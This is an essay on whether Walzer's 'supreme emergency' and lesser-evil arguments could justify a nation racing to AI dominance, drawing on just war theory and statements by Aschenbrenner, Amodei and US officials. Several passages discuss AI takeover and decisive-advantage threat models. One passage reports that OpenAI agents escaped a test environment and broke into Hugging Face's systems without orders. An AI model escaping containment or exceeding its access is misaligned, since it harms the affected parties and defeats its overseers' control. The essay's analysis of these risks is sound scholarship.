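# Supreme emergency and lesser-evil arguments for a nation racing to AI dominance

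## What do people mean when they say a nation must win the AI race?

Since about 2024, a number of American officials, company heads and writers have argued that the United States must develop the most advanced artificial intelligence before China does. Some want this for ordinary reasons of trade and prestige. Others believe that whoever gets there first could dominate everyone else, possibly permanently. That belief gives them a reason to tolerate much that they would normally condemn.

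Moral philosophers have discussed that kind of reasoning mostly in connection with war. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American political theorist Michael Walzer used the term "supreme emergency" for a danger so close and so terrible that a state may override the rights of innocent people to avert it. A lesser-evil justification is the more general claim that an act which infringes someone's rights is permissible because it prevents a much greater harm. Few advocates of racing use Walzer's term, but their case seems to need an argument of this kind.

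### What there is to win

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most cognitive work. Definitions differ on which people it must match; *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses the most competent humans as the standard. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people, and the paper suggests it might do so by as much as people exceed frogs or fieldmice. Nobody knows when either will arrive. The paper cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, whose estimates gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few think it already exists.

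A lot depends on how long the step from AGI to superintelligence would take. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that a machine able to design better machines could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation builds a more capable successor without human help. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, has likened this to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). AI already does part of the work of building AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that models write most of the code at major AI companies. But writing code under human direction is still some way short of designing a successor without people. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues add that even brilliant ideas must pass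 through procurement and production before they change much.

If an intelligence explosion did happen, a small head start could become an enormous one. Strategists call the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for a state to secure the outcomes it wants against all others and to keep that position. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, is the best-known account of how AI might produce one. Aschenbrenner's model is the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with roughly 20 to 30 years' lead in military technology destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 3,000 or more. He argues that billions of automated scientists could open a gap of that size in a few years, and that a lead of one to three years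 on superintelligence might then be as decisive as the coalition's was.

Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons, so the comparison works only if AI could overcome a nuclear deterrent. Aschenbrenner argues that it could, because better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could disable them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile that survived. This is the most speculative part of his case. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence devised them. Other analysts expect espionage to erode any lead before its owner could exploit it.

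### The rules that racing might break

Just war theory is a long tradition of thought about when war can be right and how to fight it. It has three parts. *Jus ad bellum* covers the decision to go to war, including whether a state has a just cause (the standard one is defence against attack), whether force is a last resort, and whether the good at stake is in proportion to the harm. *Jus in bello* covers conduct during the war. *Jus post bellum*, a more recent addition, covers what victors owe the defeated, including fair terms, limits on occupation, and help with rebuilding.

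The most important rule of conduct here is noncombatant immunity, which forbids soldiers to aim at people who take no part in the fighting. It permits some civilian deaths if the attacker foresees but does not intend them and they are not excessive relative to the military gain. On the traditional view, the rule binds both sides equally, so even a country with an excellent cause may not bomb a residential district. Walzer meant his supreme emergency as a narrow exception to this rule.

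The United States and China are not at war over AI, and most of the race involves no force. Just war theory is still useful because it is the most developed body of thought about what a state may do to outsiders for its own safety. But it is hard to show that a doctrine about conduct in a war already under way also applies to a peacetime technology programme.

### Who makes the argument

Aschenbrenner gives the fullest statement of this view, writing that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake" and that "the United States must win". He argues that a dictator with superintelligence could conquer other countries and, at home, replace soldiers and police with machines that never mutiny, removing the usual ways dictatorships end. His argument is less chauvinist than the slogans suggest, because he says he favours democracy out of uncertainty about the right values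 and wants institutions that can correct their mistakes.

Later in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Trump administration then adopted the language of a race. An opinion piece in Common Dreams (2026), sharply hostile to the administration, summarises the main documents. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 contains over 90 measures, and David Sacks, who coordinated it, justified it by saying that the United States must win to remain the leading economic and military power. Executive Order 14363, of November 2025, launched the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to apply AI to scientific research. The order says America is in a race for global technological dominance and compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition.

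These official statements are weaker than they sound. A country can want to stay ahead in AI, just as it wanted to stay ahead in steel or aircraft, without believing that a single breakthrough will decide the world's future.

American leaders went further in September 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a Breitbart News event on 8 September that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", and that if China pulled away on AI "nothing else would matter", as The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* reports. According to the article, his remarks were probably aimed at Americans who object to large data centres near their homes. Five days later a reporter asked President Donald Trump whether the industry should slow down or accept stricter regulation. Trump replied that the country was ahead of China and should stay there, and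 that "whoever wins AI wins". Taken literally, this means that winning the AI race brings a decisive advantage, but Trump was speaking at a golf tournament and it may have been only an offhand remark.

Amodei's version is the hardest to classify, because he wants both a lead and a slowdown. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, partly by denying rivals the chips, and then share the benefits with countries that supported it. Anthropic has since made a similar case in a paper on two scenarios for 2028. In one, authoritarian governments shape the rules of AI and automate repression. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He hoped to gain "an extra year or two" for safety work before models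 reach critical levels of capability (quoted in Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns against racing ahead on AI models*).

He also argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because a Chinese lead would let those projects "militarily dominate democracies". Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes the passage and objects that it leaves out most of the steps between a lead and military dominance. He asks which capability the lead would be in, how large it would be, and how long it would last. China could have better robots while the United States has a better mathematical reasoner, and a country with a high benchmark score still has to source minerals and build drones.

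Amodei and Aschenbrenner both think a country can use its lead to make AI safer, which puts them closer on this point than their reputations suggest. Aschenbrenner imagines a six-month pause in the middle of an intelligence explosion, which a country two years ahead could take without losing its lead but a country two months ahead could not. Amodei, writing after a summer in which AI agents had broken out of their test environments, thinks it is time to start using the lead for safety.

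### The argument in five premises

None of these speakers lays out the argument step by step. The reconstruction below is meant to include everything the conclusion needs.

1. Some state will gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI.
2. If the rival gains it, the rival will use it to dominate others.
3. That would be a catastrophe of the gravest kind.
4. Getting there first is the only way, or the best way, to prevent it.
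5. Preventing it justifies means that would otherwise be wrong.

Therefore the state may use such means to get there first. None of the five premises is specific to one country, so an official in Beijing could assert them all with the United States as the rival.

The opening premise uses the word "will", but most of the evidence supports at best "might". It also assumes that the winner is a state. Rendall and colleagues argue that a superintelligence that escaped human control could itself become dominant, in which case no nation would win the race. Amodei allows for this possibility in his passage on China. He fears that Chinese projects would risk losing control of their systems and that, if they kept control, they would dominate democracies.

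The argument depends on what "dominate" means. Political philosophers often use domination to mean being subject to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not the other uses it. On that definition, a rival dominates everyone as soon as it has a decisive advantage, so the second premise is close to true by definition. But the claim of catastrophe must then cover subjection without invasion or repression, which is much harder to accept. If domination means conquest or forced political change, it is clearly catastrophic, but the second premise becomes a prediction about what a government would do. Aschenbrenner writes that he does not know the Chinese leadership's intentions and that it might behave responsibly. He rests his case on the leadership's record and the size of the stakes. His argument is therefore about risk, and the size of that risk depends on disputed evidence about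 China's aims.

The fourth premise can mean that racing is the only way to avert the catastrophe or that it is the best way, and these lead to different arguments. If racing is the only way, the case resembles a plea of necessity, which is what a supreme emergency requires. If it is merely the best of several ways, the case becomes a comparison of harms that must include every alternative. Aschenbrenner leans towards "only". He calls a safety treaty "fanciful" because the incentive to break it would be too strong. In the 1980s the superpowers could cut their nuclear arsenals safely because each kept thousands of warheads, so a cheat who built a few hundred more gained little. Where a few months' head start could be decisive, a secret crash programme might win outright, and each side would expect the other to try. Rendall and colleagues reply that racing could also end badly: the rival may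 win anyway, the race may cause a war, or people may lose control of the technology. They want Washington to pursue safety both on its own and in cooperation with others. Amodei's three-step plan ends in global coordination, so he cannot think that the lead is the only tool.

Hardly anyone states the last premise openly. Bessent comes closest, because if nothing else would matter after a defeat, it is hard to see what would be too much to sacrifice to prevent one. But he was talking about the defence budget at a media event, and it would be unfair to read a theory of permissible wrongdoing into his remark. The argument still needs the premise, because without it the argument shows only that winning is important, and many important goals do not make it permissible to break moral rules.

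### What would need justifying

Many of the things a racing state does, such as funding research, training engineers and building power stations, wrong no one and need no special justification. Four kinds of conduct do need one, and a justification that is good enough for one kind may fail for another.

The most pervasive harm of racing is the risk it imposes on everyone. Aschenbrenner concedes that with only a two-month lead the United States would "almost certainly" rush through its own intelligence explosion without time to get key decisions right. That risk extends to Brazilians and Nigerians, who have no say in American policy and will not necessarily share in the gains. The danger is no longer wholly hypothetical. According to Common Dreams, in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without any human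 ordering it. The incident was far from a catastrophe, but developers had failed to contain systems much weaker than the ones they are racing to build.

Sabotage or attack on a rival's programme is the most familiar wrong, and the one to which the rules of war apply most directly. Aschenbrenner expects "a big incentive to try to disable the enemy superintelligence clusters" before their owner pulls irreversibly ahead. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang warned in March 2025 that a state openly seeking a monopoly on superintelligence would provoke sabotage by its rivals, up to attacks on data centres. Such a strike would hit a country that had attacked no one. It might also kill technicians or cut power to a nearby city, so the principle of noncombatant immunity would apply too. Export controls on chips also slow a rival, but withholding a sale is much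 less serious than destroying a building.

The race gives governments a reason to claim emergency powers at home. Aschenbrenner wants the state to "radically lock down" the AI labs and says the labs have a duty to work with the military and the intelligence agencies. Some secrecy of this kind is probably sensible, but it also moves important decisions out of public view. Officials can use the same reasoning to override residents who object to a data centre or to dismiss calls for regulation. Common Dreams reported that on 14 September 2026 Trump said the only control AI needed was a strong, smart president.

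Finally, winning can mean ruling over others after victory. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to "use that lead to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world". Once victory was certain, he would have it offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting limits on the technology. China would accept because it had no other option, and other countries would depend on the winner's continued good will. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that it is "deeply unclear" whether political systems have the maturity to wield power on this scale. Aschenbrenner also sees the temptation such power brings, and puts his hope in the wisdom of the framers of the American constitution. Under that constitution Americans can vote and appeal to courts, but people in other countries would have no vote on how the United States used its lead.

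## What is Walzer's supreme emergency doctrine, and does it hold?

The phrase "supreme emergency" comes from Winston Churchill. In 1939, as the minister in charge of the British navy, he wanted to mine the coastal waters of neutral Norway to stop Swedish iron ore from reaching Germany. He defended this breach of Norway's rights by calling Britain's situation a supreme emergency. Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, thinks he was wrong. The Allied armies had not yet fought a battle, the British had full confidence in their navy, and Churchill was hoping for a quick victory, with no defeat in sight. British ships laid the mines on 8 April 1940, Germany invaded Norway the next day, and the ore kept reaching Germany for the rest of the war.

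Walzer thinks politicians use words like "crisis" and "emergency" to prepare people for brutality. He still kept the phrase "supreme emergency" because he thinks some dangers really are worse than the ordinary dangers of war, and he wanted a way to identify them.

### Two conditions

Walzer holds that civilians have an individual right not to be attacked, which does not weaken because their government's cause is bad. Soldiers who believe in their own cause will feel pressure to break the rules for its sake. A sliding scale would accommodate them by allowing a side to do more the more just its cause is. Walzer rejects this because it gradually erodes the rules, and because soldiers who merely believe they are in the right will use it too. He wants armies to keep the rules in full until the very last minute, and his maxim is "do justice unless the heavens are (really) about to fall". Even then,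 civilians keep their rights, so a leader who overrides those rights still wrongs them. Philosophers call this kind of view threshold deontology, because the prohibition holds until the harm of respecting it passes some very high level.

The danger must meet two conditions. It must be imminent, and it must be "of an unusual and horrifying kind".

Imminent defeat is not enough by itself to create a supreme emergency, because then any losing side could do as it liked. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin wrote that no agreement against bombing would hold in wartime, because a man with his back to the wall will use whatever weapon he has. Walzer replies that every side facing defeat has its back to the wall, and that it matters whether defeat would bring a small loss of territory, a heavy indemnity, or the murder of millions.

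A serious danger must also be imminent. If it is some way off, there is time to arm or find allies, and Walzer permits no attack on innocent people "so long as other means of fighting and winning are available". Bellamy (2004), in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, takes imminence to mean that the danger is present and real, so that fear of a future danger does not count, and so near that leaders have no alternative left.

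It is less clear how horrifying the danger must be. Walzer's model is Nazism, and he assumes, fairly it seems, that its final victory would have been immeasurably awful. He also thinks a threat to enslave or exterminate a single nation would be enough, "though not without hesitation and worry". His reason is that a world where entire peoples "are enslaved or massacred is literally unbearable".

But in the same passage he calls "the survival and freedom of political communities" the highest values of international society. A country can lose its freedom without anyone being massacred, so it is unclear whether conquest by an ordinary empire would be enough. Bellamy takes Walzer to mean massacre on a large scale. Walzer's treatment of Japan also suggests a high bar, because he describes its conquests as "a more ordinary sort of military expansion" and says they never threatened peace and freedom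 as the Nazis did. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, treats exactly what must be at stake as a question that readers of Walzer still have to settle.

### The bombing of German cities

Walzer tests the doctrine on Britain's air war against Germany. By his figures, British bombing killed some 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians, and seriously injured another 780,000. In June 1940 a directive still forbade indiscriminate bombing, but that November, after the German raid on Coventry, Bomber Command told its crews to aim at the centre of a city. By early 1942 their orders were to aim at built-up areas, not dockyards or aircraft factories. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, thought that bombing working-class districts could make a third of Germans homeless by 1943.

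Technology was part of the reason. British bombers could fly effectively only at night, and a 1941 study found that only about two-thirds of the planes sent out attacked their target, and only a third of those dropped their bombs within five miles of it. So if Britain wanted to bomb Germany, it would have to bomb cities.

Walzer dismisses two popular defences of the policy, reprisal and revenge. Churchill claimed that Londoners would vote overwhelmingly to repay Germany in kind. But a 1941 poll found that only 45% of people in central London favoured reprisal raids, compared with about three-quarters in the rural north of England, which the Germans had barely bombed.

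The military argument is more serious. Walzer asks readers to imagine that they hold power in Britain after the fall of France, and that without attacks on cities the chance of ever defeating Germany would be radically lower. They must decide whether to wager a "determinate crime", the killing of innocent people, against an "immeasurable evil", a Nazi triumph. Walzer thinks they must make the wager, but only if there is no reasonable chance of another way, they have studied the case as closely as they can, and their fear is not hysterical or self-serving.

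He applies this to the two years from the summer of 1940 to the summer of 1942. By July 1942 Churchill himself said that the Russian army's successes and American entry into the war had opened other possibilities. The bombing should have stopped then, but it increased. Most of the German civilians killed by British bombers died after the emergency had passed, some of them in Dresden in February 1945, when the Allies had virtually won. Walzer gives about 100,000 deaths for Dresden, which is much too high. A commission of historians appointed by the city concluded in 2010 that up to 25,000 people died. The lower figure doesn't affect his argument, because the emergency was over before the raid.

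The end of the emergency is hard to date, even with hindsight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* puts the end of Walzer's period at roughly the close of 1941, half a year before the date he gives in his chapter. A government in the middle of a war would find this harder, and would have reasons to continue its emergency measures.

After 1942, defenders of the bombing said that it would shorten the war and save lives overall. Historians dispute that claim, but Walzer thinks the argument fails even if the claim is true. In his view, a nation may override civilians' rights on the basis of such calculations only to avoid a defeat that would bring disaster to a political community, not to win faster or more completely.

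Walzer condemns the atomic bombing of Hiroshima by the same reasoning. Truman's advisers expected the war to last late into 1946 and to cause as many as a million more American casualties, with Japanese losses much higher. Walzer says the argument had changed from "if we don't do this, they will do something terrible" in 1940 to "if we don't do this, we will do something terrible" in 1945, because American policy would cause the deaths that the bombing was meant to avert. The United States had demanded unconditional surrender and was already burning Japanese cities. It could have asked for less, and Walzer thinks it owed the Japanese people an attempt to negotiate.

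The history of the bomb also shows that an emergency can end while the programme it created goes on. Many of the scientists who urged Roosevelt to build the bomb were refugees from Europe who feared that Hitler would get it first. In November 1944 the Americans discovered that German scientists had made little progress. Walzer says this ended the scientists' own supreme emergency, but by then they could not control what happened to their work.

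### Why the leader is still guilty

Walzer thinks that a leader who bombs a city in a supreme emergency has dirty hands. The idea goes back to his 1973 essay, *Political Action*, on the problem of dirty hands. The philosophers Thomas Nagel and R. B. Brandt had been arguing about whether a person can face a choice in which every option is wrong. Nagel worried that this could happen when someone must either break an important moral principle or allow a disaster. Brandt thought it could not, because there were always guidelines to follow and calculations to make.

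Walzer sided with Nagel. Years later, in a remark quoted in *50 Years of Dirty Hands*, he said he had been thinking about torture, and about a decent person, perhaps fighting for the French in a bad cause, who thinks torture is wrong but has to deal with a possible terrorist attack. He thought other philosophers made things too easy for themselves, either by forbidding torture absolutely or by weighing costs and benefits. Most analytic philosophers thought his essay was deeply flawed.

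In 1973 Walzer let leaders dirty their hands for fairly modest reasons. For example, a good politician could buy a corrupt ward boss's votes by promising school construction contracts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he later moved a long way from this view. In *Emergency ethics*, a 1988 lecture at the US Air Force Academy, he reserved dirty hands for cases in which the danger is "communal death".

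The lecture also tries to explain why a community's survival could outweigh the rights of innocent people. On this account, a political community is more than its living members because it carries a way of life from earlier generations to later ones, and people care deeply that it should continue. An individual may choose to die rather than do wrong, but a leader holds office to protect other people and may not choose martyrdom for them. Walzer saw the danger of making the community a fetish, and he insisted that the state is only the community's instrument.

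Walzer thinks leaders who kill innocent people in a supreme emergency can act rightly and still be guilty, because the victims never lost their rights. In *Just and Unjust Wars* he says that such leaders "are murderers, though in a good cause". He does not want courts to punish them, but he wants some other way to assign blame, and admits that what it should be is "radically unclear".

Walzer's example is Arthur Harris, who ran Bomber Command from early 1942. After the war Harris, unlike other well-known commanders, received no peerage, and Westminster Abbey had a plaque for the fighter pilots but none for his crews. Walzer thinks this was cruel to men who had done what their leaders asked. But because Churchill never admitted that the bombing was wrong, withholding these honors at least partly reaffirmed the rules. He says it would have been better if Churchill had told the country what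 wrong it had done to survive.

The philosopher Kai Nielsen thinks this is a muddle. In his view, a leader should choose the lesser evil and may understandably feel guilty afterwards, but has done nothing wrong. Nielsen's view is simpler, but it makes it harder to explain why Britain would owe the people of Hamburg anything if the bombing had been justified, and it seems clear that Britain would. A person can do the best thing available and still owe an apology or compensation to those harmed. Guilt in that sense is reasonable, but it does little to restrain leaders, since those most willing to override rights may be the least troubled afterwards.

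### Rawls's version

The American political philosopher John Rawls took up the idea in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He agreed with Walzer that Britain could set aside the protection of German civilians for a time, and he also condemned Hiroshima and the fire-bombing of Japanese cities. He dated Britain's emergency from the fall of France to at least late 1941, when the Soviet Union had held off the first German assault, and allowed that it might have lasted through the battle of Stalingrad.

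Rawls differs from Walzer mainly on who may claim the exemption. He gives it only to peoples he calls well-ordered, meaning liberal democracies and other decent societies that respect basic human rights and do not fight wars of aggression. On his view, Britain was justified in bombing German cities in 1940, but Germany could not have claimed the exemption had it been in Britain's position. He bases Britain's exemption on the evil that Nazism threatened to civilised life everywhere and on the danger to constitutional democracy in Europe, and says much less about guilt.

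Rawls also argues that a leader may not simply refuse. Some religious traditions always forbid intentionally killing innocent people. Rawls thinks a statesman may hold such a belief personally but may not let a whole society perish for it, since many citizens do not share it. This is a good argument against imposing a religious doctrine on others, but it is much weaker if the leader refuses because the people under the bombs have rights, a reason any citizen could accept.

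### Would it have worked?

Bellamy objects that the exemption contradicts Walzer's own theory of rights, weakens the most important rule of war, and rests on a false picture of both history and strategy.

The charge that Walzer contradicts himself can be answered. Bellamy says that if leaders may override civilian immunity, it was conditional all along, and that Walzer has slipped into the utilitarianism he rejects elsewhere. But Walzer openly calls his view a "utilitarianism of extremity", and a right can coherently be very weighty without being absolute. *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”* (Lund, 2011) defends him along these lines, arguing that the exemption is tightly limited and fits his general view that morality has several sources. The worry that the exemption weakens the rule is more practical, and Bellamy is right that the law makes no such exception. When he wrote, leaders of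 almost a hundred states could face charges at the International Criminal Court for ordering direct attacks on civilians, whatever their reasons.

Bellamy's historical objection is stronger. Walzer's scenario, which he calls a "morally important fantasy", gives Britain a choice between bombing cities and probable defeat. Bellamy replies that the air force had been preparing to bomb cities for twenty years. In 1918 the chief of the air staff was already recommending bombing densely populated industrial centres to break workers' morale. Hugh Trenchard, who led the force after the First World War, said that the army's aim was to defeat the enemy's army, while his was to defeat the enemy nation.

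In the early 1930s another officer, John Slessor, lectured on an alternative, which was to use aircraft against supply lines, communications and headquarters in close support of the army. The US air force used such methods to great effect before D-Day. Bellamy argues that the government would have had more options in 1940 if Slessor had been running the air force.

This shows that Britain may not have met the exemption's conditions, not that the exemption is wrong in principle. It also exposes a gap in Walzer's account. He considers whether leaders have any alternative at the moment of decision but pays little attention to how they came to have none. A state that spends two decades preparing only for a terrible option should not get the same permission as one that looked for alternatives and found none.

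To be justified, the bombing also had to work. Bellamy points out that German production in July 1944, after two years of heavy raids, was more than three times its February 1942 level. Daniel Statman's 2006 paper "Supreme Emergencies Revisited" raises the problem of success more generally. Killing innocent people to prevent a disaster makes sense only if it is likely to prevent the disaster, and in 1940 there was little reason to think that bombing cities would stop Hitler. The case for an exemption is usually made when a country is desperate, which is also when its remaining options are unlikely to succeed.

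Walzer could answer that he never required certainty. A wager is not an experiment, as he puts it, and when the evil is immeasurable, even a modest improvement in the odds could be worth a lot. But I think this reasoning would let even a tiny chance of averting the evil justify almost any crime, which Walzer would not accept. He needs to require a good chance of success, judged on the evidence leaders have at the time, and Britain's evidence in 1941 was that most of its bombers could not find their targets.

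Bellamy would forbid deliberate attacks on civilians but let leaders in an emergency accept more civilian deaths as a side effect of attacks on military targets. This would have ruled out the raids on housing but allowed heavier attacks on targets such as railways and oil refineries. In *The supreme emergency of war*, Neu questions how much this solves. He argues that a leader with moral reasons to do something that will foreseeably kill innocent people is already in a supreme emergency, whether or not the killing is intentional. The distinction between intending and foreseeing may still matter, but Neu is surely right that killing people as a side effect also needs a justification.

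### Why a state, and why these victims?

Individuals do not normally get such an exemption. If a murderer is chasing me and I can escape only by killing a bystander, most people think I may not do it. Why, then, may a government kill innocent people to save its country?

Walzer found this difficult. He considered the answer that a nation contains more people, but rejected it because it would give large nations greater rights than small ones. He admitted he was not sure he could justify treating the two cases differently unless he gave the life of a community "a kind of transcendence", which he did not think it had. In his 1988 lecture, he tried to give a better justification.

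C. A. J. Coady, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dirty hands, thinks the supreme emergency exemption is biased toward states. Walzer condemns terrorism without exceptions, yet he permits Britain to kill civilians deliberately to influence their government, which is terrorism on many definitions. If a state may do this to save its people, a stateless people facing massacre should be allowed to do it too. Coady does not want to extend the exemption to terrorists, so he rejects it for everyone.

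Walzer's appeal to community doesn't help him here, because the Armenians in 1915 were also a community, and they had no state to protect them. It would be more consistent to grant Coady's point and drop the privilege for states. The test would then be whether a people faces massacre or enslavement, whoever acts for it. This result is uncomfortable, although few armed movements that kill civilians could honestly say that they face extermination, that killing civilians would prevent it, and that nothing else could.

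Waldron asks whether the doctrine applies neutrally, so that an enemy could use it too. Bellamy cites Serbs in Bosnia and Kosovo in the 1990s, who could have said that defeat would bring massacre and expulsion. He doesn't find the claim plausible, but he thinks Walzer's doctrine leaves room for it. Rawls rules out some of these cases by excluding aggressors and tyrannies. That seems right in principle, since a government shouldn't gain permissions from a danger that its own crimes created. But it helps little in practice, because aggressors rarely describe themselves as aggressors.

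The civilians who are killed have the strongest complaint. Christopher Toner, in a 2005 paper on the exemption, asks why innocent people should die to save a community that isn't theirs. Walzer makes this harder to answer by refusing to say that German civilians deserved to be bombed. He points out that Allied bombers did not aim at built-up areas in occupied France, and that people would have found the wager much more difficult if it had required deliberately slaughtering French civilians. But French and German civilians had the same rights, so if the wager was justified, bombing French or even Swiss cities would also have been justified if it would have helped as much.

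I don't think any answer to Toner would satisfy a victim. The best reply is that refusing to act leaves far more innocent people to die, and that they have a complaint too. Whether this is enough depends on how much worse one thinks it is to kill people than to fail to save them. Nearly everyone who accepts the exemption thinks it is much worse, which is why the threshold has to be so high. Coleman, in *Even Dirtier Hands in War* (2015), argues that supreme emergency needs no special rules, because it is just one case in which a large-scale violation of rights is justified. If so, Toner's question becomes whether such violations are ever justified.

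### Is it a permission at all?

Brian Orend, a Canadian just war theorist, thinks that even a supreme emergency does not permit a leader to attack civilians. In a true supreme emergency, he says, every option open to the leader involves a severe moral violation, so whatever the leader does will be wrong. But a leader who attacks civilians may have an excuse, as a person acting under extreme duress does. An excuse means only that we should not fully blame the person who did it, whereas a justification would make the act right.

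Orend's view that duress partly excuses leaders in a supreme emergency has an advantage for the law, since an excuse leaves the rule unchanged. It also fits the intuition that nobody should be proud of what Bomber Command did. But duress is a strange description of the British cabinet's situation, since the cabinet pursued the bombing for years, with committees and scientific advice. The excuse also doesn't tell leaders whether they should bomb a city, only that either choice would be wrong but partly excused. If Orend thinks they should bomb it, he is in effect permitting it, and if he thinks they should not, he agrees with the absolutists.

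Absolutists say leaders may not deliberately kill innocent people, even in a supreme emergency. The English philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe defended this view in "Mr Truman's Degree", a pamphlet protesting against Oxford's decision to give Truman an honorary degree. She argued that choosing to kill innocent people as a means to an end is always murder, and that no end makes murder permissible. Walzer agrees that it is murder but thinks a leader may commit it in a supreme emergency. In his view, refusing to do so even if the heavens fall is not "for most people a plausible moral doctrine", especially against aggression like Hitler's. Orend also thinks that absolute compliance with the prohibition is unrealistic and unreasonable.

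I agree with Walzer over Anscombe here, though not because his view is more popular. If killing a thousand innocent people were the only way to prevent the extermination of ten million, and it was nearly certain to work, refusing would be very hard to defend to the ten million. Anscombe could reply that real leaders never know that these conditions hold, and that a leader who is prepared to consider murder will find reasons for it sooner than one who is not. I find this reply much more persuasive than the absolute prohibition itself. The British bombing of German cities supports it, because a policy that may have begun in a real emergency continued for nearly three years after the emergency ended and became the precedent for Tokyo and Hiroshima.

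### The version that survives

The most defensible version of the doctrine keeps Walzer's maxim but drops his special concern for states. Under this version, the rights of innocent people yield only to prevent a vastly greater harm, such as the massacre or enslavement of a people, and the same rule applies to everyone. It also includes Rawls's point that a government cannot invoke an emergency that its own aggression created.

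A supreme emergency exception requires more than Walzer's two conditions, that the danger be close and of the right kind. Leaders must also have looked seriously for other means. That includes asking whether they could give up some of their own aims, as the United States could have done in 1945, and whether they neglected alternatives earlier. There must be good evidence that the act will work. The act must stop when the danger recedes, and someone other than the leaders must be able to say when that is. Afterwards the state must admit the wrong and answer for it to the victims.

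Britain's bombing of German cities probably fails this test, even in the worst months of 1940 and 1941. The danger was as great as Walzer says, and it was imminent. But there was little evidence that bombing cities would avert it, and the air force had alternatives it had chosen not to develop. If so, the standard example of a justified supreme emergency was not justified, and a better example from modern history is hard to think of. An absolutist and a careful follower of Walzer would then agree about nearly every actual case, and disagree mainly about whether to tell a government that the exception exists.

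## Does the AI race meet the conditions for a supreme emergency?

On a strict reading of the doctrine, the AI race plainly does not meet the conditions for a supreme emergency. *Even Dirtier Hands in War* lists conditions that the state must be the victim of aggression and about to lose the war, and that defeat must bring extreme and widespread violations of basic rights. Nobody has attacked the United States over AI, and the country is not fighting a war over it.

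But Walzer himself used the idea outside these limits. He thought nuclear deterrence was a response to a supreme emergency, although the superpowers were not fighting each other. He also wrote that the scientists who urged Roosevelt to build the atomic bomb had "their own supreme emergency", at a time when no country had such a weapon. So it is fairer to ask whether a peacetime race could meet each condition.

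### The case that it does

The argument is strongest if progress is sudden. If an intelligence explosion took one country's AI systems from matching people to far exceeding them within months, that country could design weapons nobody else had thought of. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have compared a state that alone possessed superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs, a comparison that also appears in Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. The Aztecs lost their state and their religion, and most of them died. If a hostile government gained that kind of power, nothing its rivals did afterwards would help, so their last chance would have been to develop superintelligence first.

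A passage in Walzer's chapter on deterrence also helps the case for racing. His defence of bombing German cities depends on Nazism being an extraordinary evil. His defence of deterrence doesn't depend on any such view of the Soviet Union, only on the claim that surrender would cost a country the values central to its existence as an independent state. He finds it intolerable that new weapons should leave "our nation, or any nation, at the mercy" of a powerful state that is ready to threaten everyone else.

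### What would a rival's lead do to everyone else?

The mildest answer is that other countries would lose influence. *Superpowers and AGI*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, is about how the United States or China might gain or lose "geopolitical power and influence". Losing influence is painful for a great power, but it falls far short of Walzer's threshold. Britain lost most of its influence in the decades after 1945, and nobody thinks it would have been justified in killing innocent people to keep it.

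At the other extreme, losing the race could mean the fate of the Aztecs. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use the word "trampling" for a state's use of an AI advantage to threaten another country's survival. If a rival's victory meant large-scale trampling, with massacre or enslavement, the danger would be horrifying enough for any version of the doctrine. Patell and Guest, however, discuss what other governments might fear from the United States.

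Subjection lies between these. The stronger state could crush the others but mostly leaves them alone, on its own terms. Walzer's remark about being at another's mercy covers this case, but he made it to justify a threat that almost nobody expected to carry out. To justify burning cities, he required a danger like Nazism. It seems reasonable to follow him and hold that the fear of subjection can justify defensive preparations, but not an attack on a data centre full of technicians or a gamble with the lives of people in other countries.

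People can easily combine the gravity of the worst of these outcomes with the likelihood of the mildest. China would very probably gain influence from a lead in AI, but we can infer little from that about how likely it would be to enslave anyone.

### Can a danger be imminent if it is years away?

Forecasts of AGI differ by decades. The 2023 survey's forecast was an even chance of AGI by 2047, 21 years away, while many people now expect it within ten. Even after AGI arrives, a rival would still have to improve its systems far beyond human ability, turn that ability into weapons, and build enough of them to matter. Rendall and colleagues report that more than half of those surveyed saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster in the five years after AI overtook people at most tasks. Even on that view, the interval between AGI and the danger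 could last for years, whereas Britain in the summer of 1940 already had German armies across the Channel.

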